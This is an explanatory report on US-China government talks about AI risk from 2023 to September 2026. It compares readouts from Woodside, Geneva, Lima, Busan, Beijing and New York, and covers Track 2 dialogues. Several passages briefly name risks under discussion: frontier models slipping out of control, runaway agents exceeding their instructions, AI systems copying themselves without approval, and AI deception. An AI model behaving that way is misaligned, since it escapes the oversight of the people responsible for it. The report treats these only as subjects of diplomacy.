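# The return of US-China government talks on artificial intelligence in 2026

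## Earlier US-China talks on AI, 2023 to 2025

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold talks on artificial intelligence. China's Foreign Ministry announced the agreement on 19 May, a few days after Trump went home, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

Xi had made much the same agreement with Trump's predecessor, Joe Biden, two and a half years earlier. It led to one session of talks, in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year to one sentence about nuclear weapons that both governments agreed on, after which the contacts stopped.

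The United States and China are the two leading developers of AI, and officials in both countries worry about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A model that can help a bank find flaws in its own software can also help a thief find them. The two countries also compete to build these models, and US export controls limit the sale to China of advanced chips, chipmaking tools and related computing services. Beijing has objected to those controls at nearly every high-level meeting described below.

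Outsiders know about these meetings mainly from readouts, the summaries that each government publishes separately. Two readouts of the same meeting can differ a good deal, and the differences are often the best available evidence of where the two sides disagreed.

### The Woodside agreement, November 2023

Biden and Xi met on 15 November 2023 at an estate in Woodside, California, in what Chinese officials usually call the San Francisco meeting. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) has one sentence on AI. According to it, the leaders saw a need to address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety through government talks.

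The Chinese account mentions the talks but does not state their purpose. *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists "China-U.S. government talks on AI" among the things the presidents agreed to promote, next to a working group on illegal drugs. Xi also named AI and climate change as emerging areas of common interest. He told Biden that American export controls, investment screening and sanctions "seriously hurt China's legitimate interests", and asked for steps to lift the sanctions. The text does not connect that complaint to the AI talks, but Chinese diplomats raised a similar one in Geneva six months later.

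The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington think tank, called the AI item a "modest deliverable" and pointed out that neither the form nor the substance of the talks was clear. The presidents had agreed that officials would meet, but left open who would attend and what they would discuss.

### The Geneva session, May 2024

American officials lowered expectations in the days before the session. According to Axios' *U.S. kicks off AI safety talks with China* (2024), they told reporters that the talks would focus on risk and safety, "with an emphasis on advanced systems", and that they expected no joint statement or other product. They ruled out joint research and said that American "technology protection policies", which include export controls, were not up for negotiation. Officials quoted in Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024) still thought it "worth opening a channel for communication",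 though they described the two countries as competing to shape the rules for AI.

The delegations met on 14 May 2024. The White House published the American account as *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024). The Chinese Foreign Ministry published its account on a departmental blog, and the newsletter Geopolitechs translated it. The table shows the two accounts side by side.

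| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of delegation | Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council; Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology | Yang Tao, director-general of the Foreign Ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs |
| Others in the room | Officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department | Officials from the science ministry, the industry ministry, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office |
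| Tone, in each side's words | "Candid and constructive" | In-depth, professional and constructive |
| Complaint about the other side | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China) | US "restrictions and pressure" in the field of AI |
| International rules | Wants a global consensus on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Wants the United Nations to play the leading role |
| What next | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what the presidents agreed in San Francisco |

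Neither side spelled out its complaint. The American complaint was probably about surveillance, disinformation and human rights, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, though this is a guess based on past American positions. There is less doubt about the Chinese complaint, which RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, read as a clear reference to the Commerce Department's export controls. Xi's words at Woodside support that reading.

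The Geneva session ended without decisions or a joint statement, as China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) reported a month later. It also produced no cooperation project or rules. The Americans had said beforehand that they expected none of this, so these results don't show that the session failed by its own standard. It is more telling that people who studied the session afterwards, including some who favour such talks, think the two sides had come to discuss different things.

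Singer (2026), who works on China and AI at the Carnegie Endowment, writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that Washington sent technical experts for a detailed conversation about the most extreme risks. Beijing sent foreign policy experts whose priority was getting the export controls lifted. The Americans had no mandate to discuss lifting them, and Washington that year rejected any trade of chips for safety commitments.

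Ryan Hass, a former US official now at the Brookings Institution, was blunter, calling the session "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared" in a conversation published in *From Geneva* (Hass and Edelman 2026). He said each side arrived with its own idea of the agenda and of what the meeting would achieve. China-US Focus, however, reported that months of preparation had gone into the session. Both accounts can be true if the preparation produced a date and a list of attendees but no common agenda.

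Sources disagree, though, about whether the people Washington sent had technical expertise. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis of which agencies in each country could carry such talks, says that technical expertise was "sorely lacking in Geneva" and that generalist diplomats and National Security Council staff ran the channel. That is hard to reconcile with Singer's reference to American technical experts, and the readouts do not settle the question. Chhabra and Center both held technology posts, but that does not mean they knew how to test a model. The Commerce Department, which houses the government's main office for testing AI models, also sent people, but neither government published their names. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, also attribute the trouble in Geneva to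 who attended, and they want both countries to pair senior officials with technical experts next time.

The accounts agree that Yang Tao led the Chinese side. His department manages relations with the United States and does not normally handle negotiations over AI governance. Geopolitechs infers that Beijing saw the talks largely as a way to steady the wider relationship, much as it had used climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. If that is right, better briefing papers would not have resolved the mismatch, because the two governments wanted the channel for different reasons.

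### The Lima statement, November 2024

For a few months a second session looked likely. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, met China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, in Beijing in late August 2024. They agreed to hold another round of AI talks "at an appropriate time", according to *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. They set no date, and the round never took place.

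Biden and Xi went further when they met for the last time as leaders on 16 November 2024 in Lima, Peru, on the sidelines of a summit of Pacific economies. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". WUTC's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), a public radio report from the summit, noted that China had never said this before. The Chinese readout includes the same phrase, which is unusual because the two readouts otherwise differ.

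The American and Chinese readouts, both printed in Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima*, differ again in the lines around the nuclear phrase. The American readout adds that the leaders saw a need to address the risks of AI systems and improve AI safety, and that they stressed developing military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner". The Chinese readout includes neither point and instead mentions international cooperation and AI for good and for all. Only the nuclear phrase can therefore count as a commitment that both governments stated in the same words.

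The commitment to human control covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the steps leading up to it. AI systems could still feed into that decision without breaking the commitment, for example by scanning radar data for incoming missiles, ranking targets for a commander or drafting the options a president chooses from. Conventional weapons, cyberattacks and civilian frontier models fall outside it. Neither readout defines "human control" or provides for verification, such as inspections, data exchanges or a procedure for one side to question the other. The commitment is also political, made in two separate press documents and not in a treaty.

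Later summaries have tended to overstate what the presidents agreed in Lima. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), from Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, says they agreed to avoid giving AI control of nuclear weapons systems, which covers far more than the decision to launch. Chinese scholars who want to build on the Lima agreement read it more cautiously. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, whose views appear in AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic. He would like the two countries to agree on red lines and on detailed, practical methods for assessing and controlling the risk, and to bring in other nuclear powers such as Russia, France and Britain.

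It is uncertain how much the Geneva talks contributed to the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. The newsletter AI Safety in China treats the statement as a product of the talks, and both governments' readouts from Lima describe the AI dialogue favorably, but neither government's account of Geneva mentions nuclear weapons. Sandia judged the results of the official talks "modest" and named the Lima statement as the most significant advance. In 2026, the Asia Society still counted it as the only concrete understanding the two countries had reached on AI.

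### The lapse of 2025 and the Busan summit

Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025 and revoked Biden's main executive order on AI safety within hours. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize essay, describes the American policy moves that followed. In February the United States declined to sign the declaration of an international AI summit in Paris. In June the government's AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told the UN Security Council that Washington rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. Meanwhile, China was endorsing multilateral oversight.

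The talks with Beijing did not survive this. The Asia Society's explanation is that diplomats and National Security Council staff had run the channel, and no agency with both technical skill and authority over frontier models had a stake in keeping it going. The State Department post that Center had filled also disappeared. Geopolitechs says that the new administration was lukewarm and that most of the real negotiation about AI had moved to chips. The two accounts are compatible, but neither fully explains why there was no second session in the eight months between Geneva and Trump's inauguration, under the administration that had wanted the talks.

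Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, their first meeting in six years. AI was a minor topic. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump in Busan* (2025), Xi mentioned AI as one of several fields with "good potential" for cooperation, along with telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious disease. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) does not mention AI talks. That omission is weak evidence by itself, because the document is a fact sheet on a trade deal rather than a full readout, but no AI talks followed.

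Under the deal, the United States suspended for one year a measure extending its export restrictions to affiliates of companies already subject to them. China agreed to suspend new controls on rare earths, metals that the electronics industry depends on, and to end its investigations of American semiconductor firms. By late 2025, the two governments were negotiating export rules in their trade talks but were not using their channel for discussing AI risk.

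### What Track 2 kept going

Unofficial meetings continued throughout. Diplomats call these Track 2, and formal talks between governments Track 1. Track 2 meetings bring together scholars, former officials and company staff, and can inform governments but not bind them. R. David Edelman, who has worked both in government and in Track 2 meetings, told Hass that their value lies in testing ideas while governments keep "total deniability". Officials can later take up a proposal or drop it.

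One such group met in Thailand in the same month as the Geneva session, and two American participants described its work in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024). In one exercise, a weapon from one imaginary country kills a pilot from another, and the first country insists that the algorithm malfunctioned. The participants concluded that nobody would believe this in a tense moment unless the government had already done a great deal of work on safety standards and transparency. The group then drafted guidelines for testing military AI and for investigating accidents, including how one country could trust that the other had found the cause and kept the weapon out of service until it was fixed. The group also spent a surprising amount of time on vocabulary. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, recalled that the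 two sides talked past each other about autonomous weapons until both wrote down their definitions.

An anonymous participant also told DefenseScoop that AI would probably not have reached the Woodside agenda without Track 2, because officials needed preparation before they could recommend such a complicated subject to their leaders. This is plausible, and the American participants did brief Pentagon officials before leaving for Thailand. But the participant has a stake in Track 2, and no official has confirmed the claim in the published sources discussed here.

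The longest-running of these exchanges is between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing. It began in October 2019 and had held twelve rounds by early 2026, according to China Focus. Private foundations funded it, and neither government contributed. Its most tangible product is a glossary of AI terms with American and Chinese definitions side by side, first published in August 2024 and updated in January 2026. Scientists had a separate series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing in March 2024, participants named five technical red lines, including one against AI systems copying themselves without human approval. In Shanghai in July 2025, they discussed deception by AI systems.

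It is unclear how much of this reached policymakers. China Focus, which is sympathetic to the dialogues, acknowledges that there is no mechanism for bringing the glossary's definitions into the American standards agency's work, and that the researchers who attend these meetings belong to different professional circles from the people who brief Congress. Chinese participants often work closer to their government, which gives them more influence at home but makes it harder for Americans to tell whether their views are independent. Another Track 2 group, on the digital economy, met in October 2025. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025) presents that group's recommendations to both governments, including proposals for more direct communication between them on digital economy issues.

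## The May 2026 agreement to talk

By the spring of 2026, American and Chinese officials had gone almost two years without a formal meeting about AI risks. The agreement to resume talks became public over two weeks in May, beginning with a newspaper report on the 6th and ending with a Chinese press briefing on the 19th. In between, Trump and his Treasury secretary described it differently, and the White House left it out of its summary of the summit.

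### From the first report to the confirmation

*The Wall Street Journal* first reported on 6 May that the US and Chinese governments were considering talks on AI, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was leading the discussions for Washington, and China had so far involved Liao Min, a vice finance minister. The two governments were considering regular meetings, and the subject might come up when Trump and Xi met in Beijing the following week, according to The Decoder's summary of the Journal's report, *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI*.

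Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026), a preview by researchers in Shanghai, lists three risks that the Journal said the talks might cover. The first was the failure or loss of control of a frontier model, and the second was autonomous weapons behaving in ways nobody intended. The third was large attacks by non-state actors, such as criminal gangs or terrorist cells, using open-weight models. The makers of these models publish the trained parameters, so anyone can run or alter them.

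The use of finance officials was a change for the Chinese side, which diplomats had led in Geneva. According to the Fudan preview, Reuters reported that the two countries' trade negotiators were now coordinating AI issues as well. The preview attributes this to the many rounds of trade talks, which had given these teams the most regular and stable channel available. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency and an obvious alternative to Bessent, had finished his term in March. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), a review that followed the summit, cites his departure as part of the reason for Bessent's prominence.

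Before the summit, China's Foreign Ministry would not confirm the Journal's report. A spokesperson said only that the two sides were in touch about arrangements for the visit and had nothing specific to release. The Fudan preview took this as a hint that AI was a key item, but the ministry could have given the same answer if AI had been a minor one.

Trump arrived in Beijing on 13 May. The delegation of business leaders included Elon Musk, Apple's Tim Cook and, as a late addition, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. On 14 May the presidents met privately for about two hours and discussed Iran, Ukraine and the Korean Peninsula, among other subjects.

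The same day, Bessent gave the fullest account of the AI plans that any official offered during the visit. He told CNBC's Joe Kernen that the two "AI superpowers" were going to start talking and would set up a protocol on best practices to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models" (CNBC, *U.S. can hold AI talks with China*, 2026).

Trump was vaguer when Bret Baier of Fox News asked whether the leaders had agreed on any AI guardrails. Officials use the word loosely for limits or safety practices, and neither government has defined it. According to the transcript that Geopolitechs published, Trump replied that the leaders had discussed guardrails, then spent much of his answer on how far ahead the United States was. He added that it was "a little hard" to propose guardrails to a competitor, though "we want to have some guardrails". TIME's *How A.I. Was the Elephant in the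 Room at the Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) described the leaders as focused on trade and as having reached no agreement on AI's future.

The White House published its summary, the *Fact Sheet* (2026), on 17 May. It covers a Board of Trade, a Board of Investment, rare earths, 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases, beef, poultry, Iran and North Korea. It does not mention AI.

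Beijing confirmed the agreement two days later, at a routine press briefing. A reporter from the state broadcaster CCTV asked about reports that the two sides had agreed on dialogue and cooperation on AI. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that the presidents had held constructive exchanges on AI and "agreed to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026*, 2026). Geopolitechs wrote after the briefing that the White House had still not formally announced the dialogue, although Trump and Bessent had "kind of confirmed it informally".

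### What each statement commits its speaker to

| Date | Speaker | On AI talks | What it commits the speaker to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May | Bessent, to CNBC | The two countries "are going to start talking" and will set up a protocol | Holding talks and trying for a protocol aimed at non-state actors, with no date or text |
| 15 May | Trump, to Fox News | An arrangement on guardrails "could be" | Nothing beyond a wish for some guardrails |
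| 15 May | Trump, to reporters on the way home | The leaders discussed "possibly working together for guardrails" | Nothing |
| 17 May | White House, in its fact sheet | No mention | Nothing |
| 19 May | Guo, for China's Foreign Ministry | The presidents "agreed to launch" a dialogue between governments | Holding talks, with no date, agenda or level of official |
| After the summit | Bessent | Talks could start "within the next four to eight weeks" | A rough start date, which China did not confirm |

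Bessent and Guo both committed their governments only to holding talks. Only Bessent named a danger the talks should reduce or something they should produce.

Press accounts presented Bessent's protocol as more settled than he did. He spoke of it in the future tense, and CNBC's list of key points says that the two countries "would establish" a protocol, but the article's opening sentence describes them as unveiling one. Neither government published a protocol that week. Four months later, Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the leaders had signed nothing on AI at the May summit.

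It is also hard to tell what the protocol would have required. In the same interview, Bessent stressed that everything American AI companies had done with the government was voluntary, so "best practices" may have meant only voluntary measures. He also did not specify whether keeping powerful models away from criminals meant guarding closed models against theft and misuse, which American companies already had reasons to do, or no longer publishing the most capable open-weight models. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes open access to model weights as typical practice among Chinese companies, so the second option would require much more of China.

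His version of the agenda was also narrower than the one in the Journal a week before. In public, he mentioned only non-state actors, not malfunctioning models or autonomous weapons. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had spoken more broadly before the summit. According to AI Safety in China, Xie called for a "race to the top" on safety and said the two sides should "check brakes before setting off". The newsletter described this as a sign that Beijing might discuss a wider range of safety issues. Guo's answer on 19 May did not clarify whether it would. Domino Theory reports Guo as saying that the dialogue's purpose was to make AI serve human progress, but in the ministry's transcript he uses that phrase to explain why the two countries need to work together in general, and he gives no purpose for the dialogue itself.

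The White House fact sheet does not mention the coming AI talks. This omission deserves more weight than the similar one after Busan in 2025, because the May document goes beyond trade to cover Iran's nuclear program and the Strait of Hormuz. Bessent, by contrast, listed the summit's three most important achievements as trade, investment and the coming talks on AI protocols. Only the first two appear in the fact sheet, which includes a board for each and describes them as the "cornerstone" of the agreement.

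Both governments' accounts of the summit were also selective about other subjects, so the omission of AI does not amount to a denial. *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (Davenport, 2026) points out that Chinese statements did not affirm the fact sheet's claims about Iran and North Korea. Trump also said that he had raised nuclear disarmament with Xi and received "a very positive response", but Foreign Minister Wang Yi's statement on the visit did not mention nuclear arms control. Most likely, officials had agreed to hold AI talks but had not yet settled enough to put in an official document. No official has said so, however, and the White House may have considered AI a lower priority than soybeans.

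Trump's recollections don't help much in deciding between these readings. According to Fudan University's review, he said before boarding the plane home on 15 May that chip controls "didn't come up" with Xi, and then that they "did come up". His remarks on guardrails are decent evidence that the leaders discussed AI, but they don't reliably show what the two settled.

The verb in the Chinese statement also matters a little, because it could indicate whether the new talks continue the old ones. Guo said the presidents had agreed to "launch" a dialogue, and Xinhua's English report has "hold". Neither has "resume", although much of the coverage did, including MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026). The topics and understandings of 2024, including the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, would presumably carry over into a continuation, but each side could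 set them aside if the talks were a fresh start under different ministries. The difference between two English translations is too slight to show what Beijing intended, and the Fudan review, written in Shanghai, treats the talks as a resumption.

### Why the talks returned in May

Most explanations begin with Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic. In April, according to the magazine article *MAD problem*, Anthropic announced that the model was too good at finding holes in cyber-defences to release publicly. Anthropic gave selected business partners access first. On the eve of the summit, Singer wrote that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already found security flaws that experts had missed for decades.

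Bessent warned that criminals or others could use AI to attack American banks on a large scale and urged the financial sector to prepare, according to Singer. He told Fox Business that the previous month had brought "a step change in the power of one large language model". The administration had preferred to leave AI companies alone, but it was now considering an order under which the government would vet new models, according to *MAD problem*.

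The CNBC interview comes closest to documenting a link between Mythos and the talks. Kernen asked how the United States would navigate the AI revolution. Bessent began with Mythos's jump in ability, predicted similar jumps from OpenAI and Google, and then moved directly to the subject of discussing guardrails with the Chinese. His answer shows that the official in charge connected the two subjects, but it does not quite show that one caused the other. When Bessent explained why the talks were possible at all, he credited America's lead in AI.

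Commentators linked the renewed talks to Mythos. ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, published as the summit began, said that the model had upset everyone's assumptions about frontier models and that AI safety was "suddenly back on the bilateral agenda". Geopolitechs had raised the same idea more tentatively in the title of an earlier piece, "Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?" On 8 May, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argued in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* that worries over Mythos's limited release showed it was time for a new dialogue. Their article advocates talks and offers little evidence of why officials agreed to them.

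The timing is consistent with Mythos having influenced the talks, since the Journal's report came about a month after Anthropic's announcement. But Mythos cannot explain the summit itself, which Trump had planned for the first week of April and postponed because of the war with Iran. The delay gave officials several weeks to react to the new model before the presidents met. It is not publicly known whether AI talks were on the agenda for the original date. Knowing this would help considerably in judging how much Mythos mattered.

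The evidence that Mythos triggered the talks is weaker on the Chinese side. State media were sceptical at first but later wrote of its "unprecedented cyber-attack capabilities", according to *MAD problem*. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, cited the model on 13 May in an essay arguing that the risks of advanced AI had become a global problem. People near the government had therefore noticed Mythos, but Guo did not mention it on 19 May, and Chinese interest in talks is older than the model. AI Safety in China records that Zhao Hai, a scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called at Davos in January for reviving the official dialogue. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks in Munich in February.

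Even a sceptic such as Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing had long sought a dialogue on AI safety, though he doubts that it would make and keep serious commitments. If he is right that Beijing already wanted talks, the change in 2026 happened mainly in Washington, and Mythos explains American behaviour better than Chinese behaviour.

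A government can want a dialogue without sharing the other side's fears. Four people who attended the Geneva session told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation had dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Mythos is harder to dismiss that way because it finds real flaws in software. It may therefore have changed what Chinese officials were willing to discuss, even if they had been willing to meet all along. This is a guess, because no Chinese official has said so publicly in the sources discussed here.

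The wish for a calmer relationship is better documented but less closely connected to AI. Wang Yi announced on 15 May that the presidents had agreed on "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", and the White House repeated the phrase in its fact sheet. Davenport describes it as a new Chinese formula, which concerns politics and economics as much as weapons. Trump and Xi also had reasons to keep relations stable for the rest of the year, as they might meet three more times, in Washington in September, at the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November and at the G20 in Miami in December.

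People in Trump's administration made the connection to AI in private. According to the Fudan preview, they told Reuters that the president's diplomatic team saw a need for channels to avoid accidental conflict and hoped to use the summit to set up a formal one for AI. Before the summit, The Standard's *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks* reported that policy experts outside government wanted a hotline for AI crises. Yet neither the fact sheet nor Guo's answer presents the AI dialogue as part of strategic stability. The think tank essay of 13 May and the Fudan review do, but only as interpretations of the policy.

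A less flattering explanation is that leaders need achievements to announce at summits, and an AI dialogue is an easy one. The Fudan preview attributes a similar view to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank. This could explain some of Bessent's enthusiasm, but if the White House had wanted the dialogue mainly for show, it would surely have put it in the fact sheet.

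MLex suggests a possible reason agreement came more easily than in 2024, when the Chinese delegation's priority was getting export controls lifted. It reports that chip controls were absent from the Beijing summit, partly because China was making progress towards self-sufficiency and saw relief as less urgent. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, likewise told Bloomberg that they were "not a major topic of discussion". Their absence is fairly well attested, apart from Trump's contradictory remarks, but the motive is MLex's inference.

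### Whether officials "returned to the negotiating table"

Accounts of the summit often conflate an agreement to talk with the talks themselves. Stan's headline refers to the presidents' conversation in May as "the last Trump-Xi AI talks". Saying that officials "returned to the negotiating table" on AI in May goes further, because it implies that delegations met to negotiate. Three encounters that month could be described this way, but only loosely.

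Both governments confirm that Trump and Xi talked about AI during their wide-ranging summit, and Guo described the exchange as constructive. The Fudan review concludes from the public outcomes, however, that AI was not a separate major item on the agenda. Part of the conversation seems to have been about which country was ahead in AI. Trump told Baier that the American lead had come up "last night" and that Xi was "very surprised" by it.

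Bessent's meeting with Vice Premier He Lifeng in South Korea on 13 May looks more like a negotiation, since they were preparing the summit's economic agreements. But neither side's account of the meeting mentions AI. Bessent wrote afterwards that they had discussed "the economic and trade relationship", and China's Commerce Ministry also said the meeting was about trade, according to CNBC.

That leaves the contacts the Journal reported between Bessent's side and Liao Min. The Fudan review supports the Journal's account, saying that the two countries' trade and economic teams had been actively engaging on AI before the summit. If "returned to the table" means only that officials were discussing AI again, this is the best evidence for it. But those contacts were about whether and how to hold a dialogue, and the summit can't have produced them because they began before it.

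Coverage that summer also described the talks as still to come. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, published by the South China Morning Post on 11 July, Chow (2026) wrote that the two countries had agreed in May "to launch a new round of talks". Three days later, MacCarthy, writing in Tech Policy Press, still called the dialogue "upcoming" and thought it might open just before an AI conference in Shanghai on 17 July, roughly the end of Bessent's four to eight weeks. The dialogue did not open then. In September, a column in Jewish World Review still referred to a dialogue that the two countries "said they would resume", and cited a Reuters report that it might happen that month.

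*China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesperson announced on 24 September that the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI at the latest round of trade consultations in the United States. The spokesperson called it the first under the trade consultation mechanism, which is consistent with the two governments having held AI talks in Geneva in 2024. The statement also doesn't rule out a session in May through another channel, but neither government has reported one.

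## The meetings from September to November 2026

The session that China's Commerce Ministry announced on 24 September had most likely taken place the previous Sunday at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. It came four months after the Beijing summit, more than twice the eight weeks Bessent had allowed. An announcement in Washington followed within days, and the presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. The New York session is the only one of these events that both governments have described as a meeting where officials discussed AI.

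### The New York session, 20 September

Plans for a September session had leaked in the second half of July. Quartz (2026), summarising a Reuters report based on five unnamed sources, wrote that Bessent would lead the American delegation and that the talks would probably come before Xi's visit to the United States on 24 September. The two governments had not settled the place, the agenda or the other participants. One source said that Beijing would spend the next month deciding which ministries to send. China reportedly wanted the talks to be technical rather than political. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group expected a first meeting to settle little beyond basic terms, "like what defines a frontier AI model".

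Beijing said almost nothing about the talks in public. On 7 September, a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about talks in the coming weeks, and spokesperson Mao Ning replied only that the two sides were in communication on AI (Shao and Feng, 2026, *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通*).

On 20 September Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng, China's lead official on trade. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the talks had been successful and had focused on trade and AI, and that the two sides had agreed to meet again (Reuters, *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI*, 2026). Bessent gave no further details. Greer, the US trade representative, described the meeting as groundwork for the summit later that week. China's state news agency published its own account the next day, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Xinhua, 2026).

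Bessent said on CNBC on 21 September that senior officials from both countries would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months to discuss AI risks and ways of communicating about them, according to Phoenix TV's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026). He also said that the two sides had agreed on a hotline, or "incident line", for AI safety incidents. Sing Tao Daily's *美中將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) adds that the aim was a shared view of the main risks, such as runaway agents. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, and a runaway agent is one that goes beyond its instructions.

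China may not have accepted the hotline by then. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) describes it as a US proposal, made in New York, for incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Bessent may have been a few days early in calling it agreed. Both governments announced an incident channel at the end of that week, but neither mentioned national security in the sentence announcing it.

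The Commerce Ministry said on 24 September that the New York talks had produced several points of consensus on trade, in exchanges that covered tariff cuts, the two new boards for trade and investment, and the extension of an earlier trade arrangement made in Kuala Lumpur. A separate sentence in its statement says that He and Bessent held the AI dialogue as the lead officials of their two countries, but mentions no consensus, topic or document. CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* gives the statement in full.

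Neither government disclosed how much of the day went to AI, and it may not have been much. Yuyuan Tantian's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, quotes a person involved on the Chinese side as saying that time had been very tight, so the two countries planned to take up concrete issues in November. It lists possible issues, beginning with which situations count as a major risk and which model behaviours count as a serious loss of control. If these questions were still open in early October, the New York session had probably not produced even the basic definitions that Triolo hoped for.

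Two very senior officials did discuss AI, but only during a trade negotiation, whereas the Geneva session had been about AI alone.

### A dialogue inside the trade talks

China sent its vice premier for trade to the New York talks, whereas it had sent diplomats to Geneva. The Commerce Ministry described the session as part of the trade consultation mechanism, the series of negotiating rounds that Bessent and He lead, which had reached its eighth round. The ministry said China would stay in close touch with Washington about follow-up work through the same mechanism.

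With Bessent and He Lifeng, the talks have the powerful sponsors that the Geneva channel lacked. The two men meet regularly whatever happens on AI, and both have direct access to their presidents. He Lifeng sat in on the leaders' talks in September and November, according to the Chinese readouts.

But having a Treasury secretary and a vice premier handle the talks fits badly with China's reported wish for technical discussions. Both are senior political officials, and the Commerce Ministry named nobody else. They may have brought specialists, or left the technical work for later. The arrangement also exposes the AI talks to problems in the trade relationship. During Xi's visit the two presidents extended their trade truce by only two months, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report. The truce would now expire in January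 2027. Its collapse would not automatically end the AI dialogue, but the same two men would be handling both. Export controls on chips are a separate difficulty because they are both a trade dispute and an AI dispute.

It is also uncertain whether the dialogue will stay in the trade channel. The passages on AI that the two governments published after Xi's visit do not place it there or name a ministry in charge. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Mao referred the reporter to "the competent department" without naming it, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. Her answer suggests that the Foreign Ministry is not running the talks, though spokespeople sometimes use such phrases to avoid a question.

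### Xi's state visit and the two September texts

Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September and met Trump at the White House on the 24th. According to Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), the official Chinese readout, Xi told Trump that both countries were major AI powers and should build on their strengths instead of guarding against each other. He said they could continue their AI dialogue, exchange views on risks and benefits, and work together against misuse of the technology. He also said AI should stay under human control. According to the readout, Trump agreed that AI matters for the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking and cooperate more.

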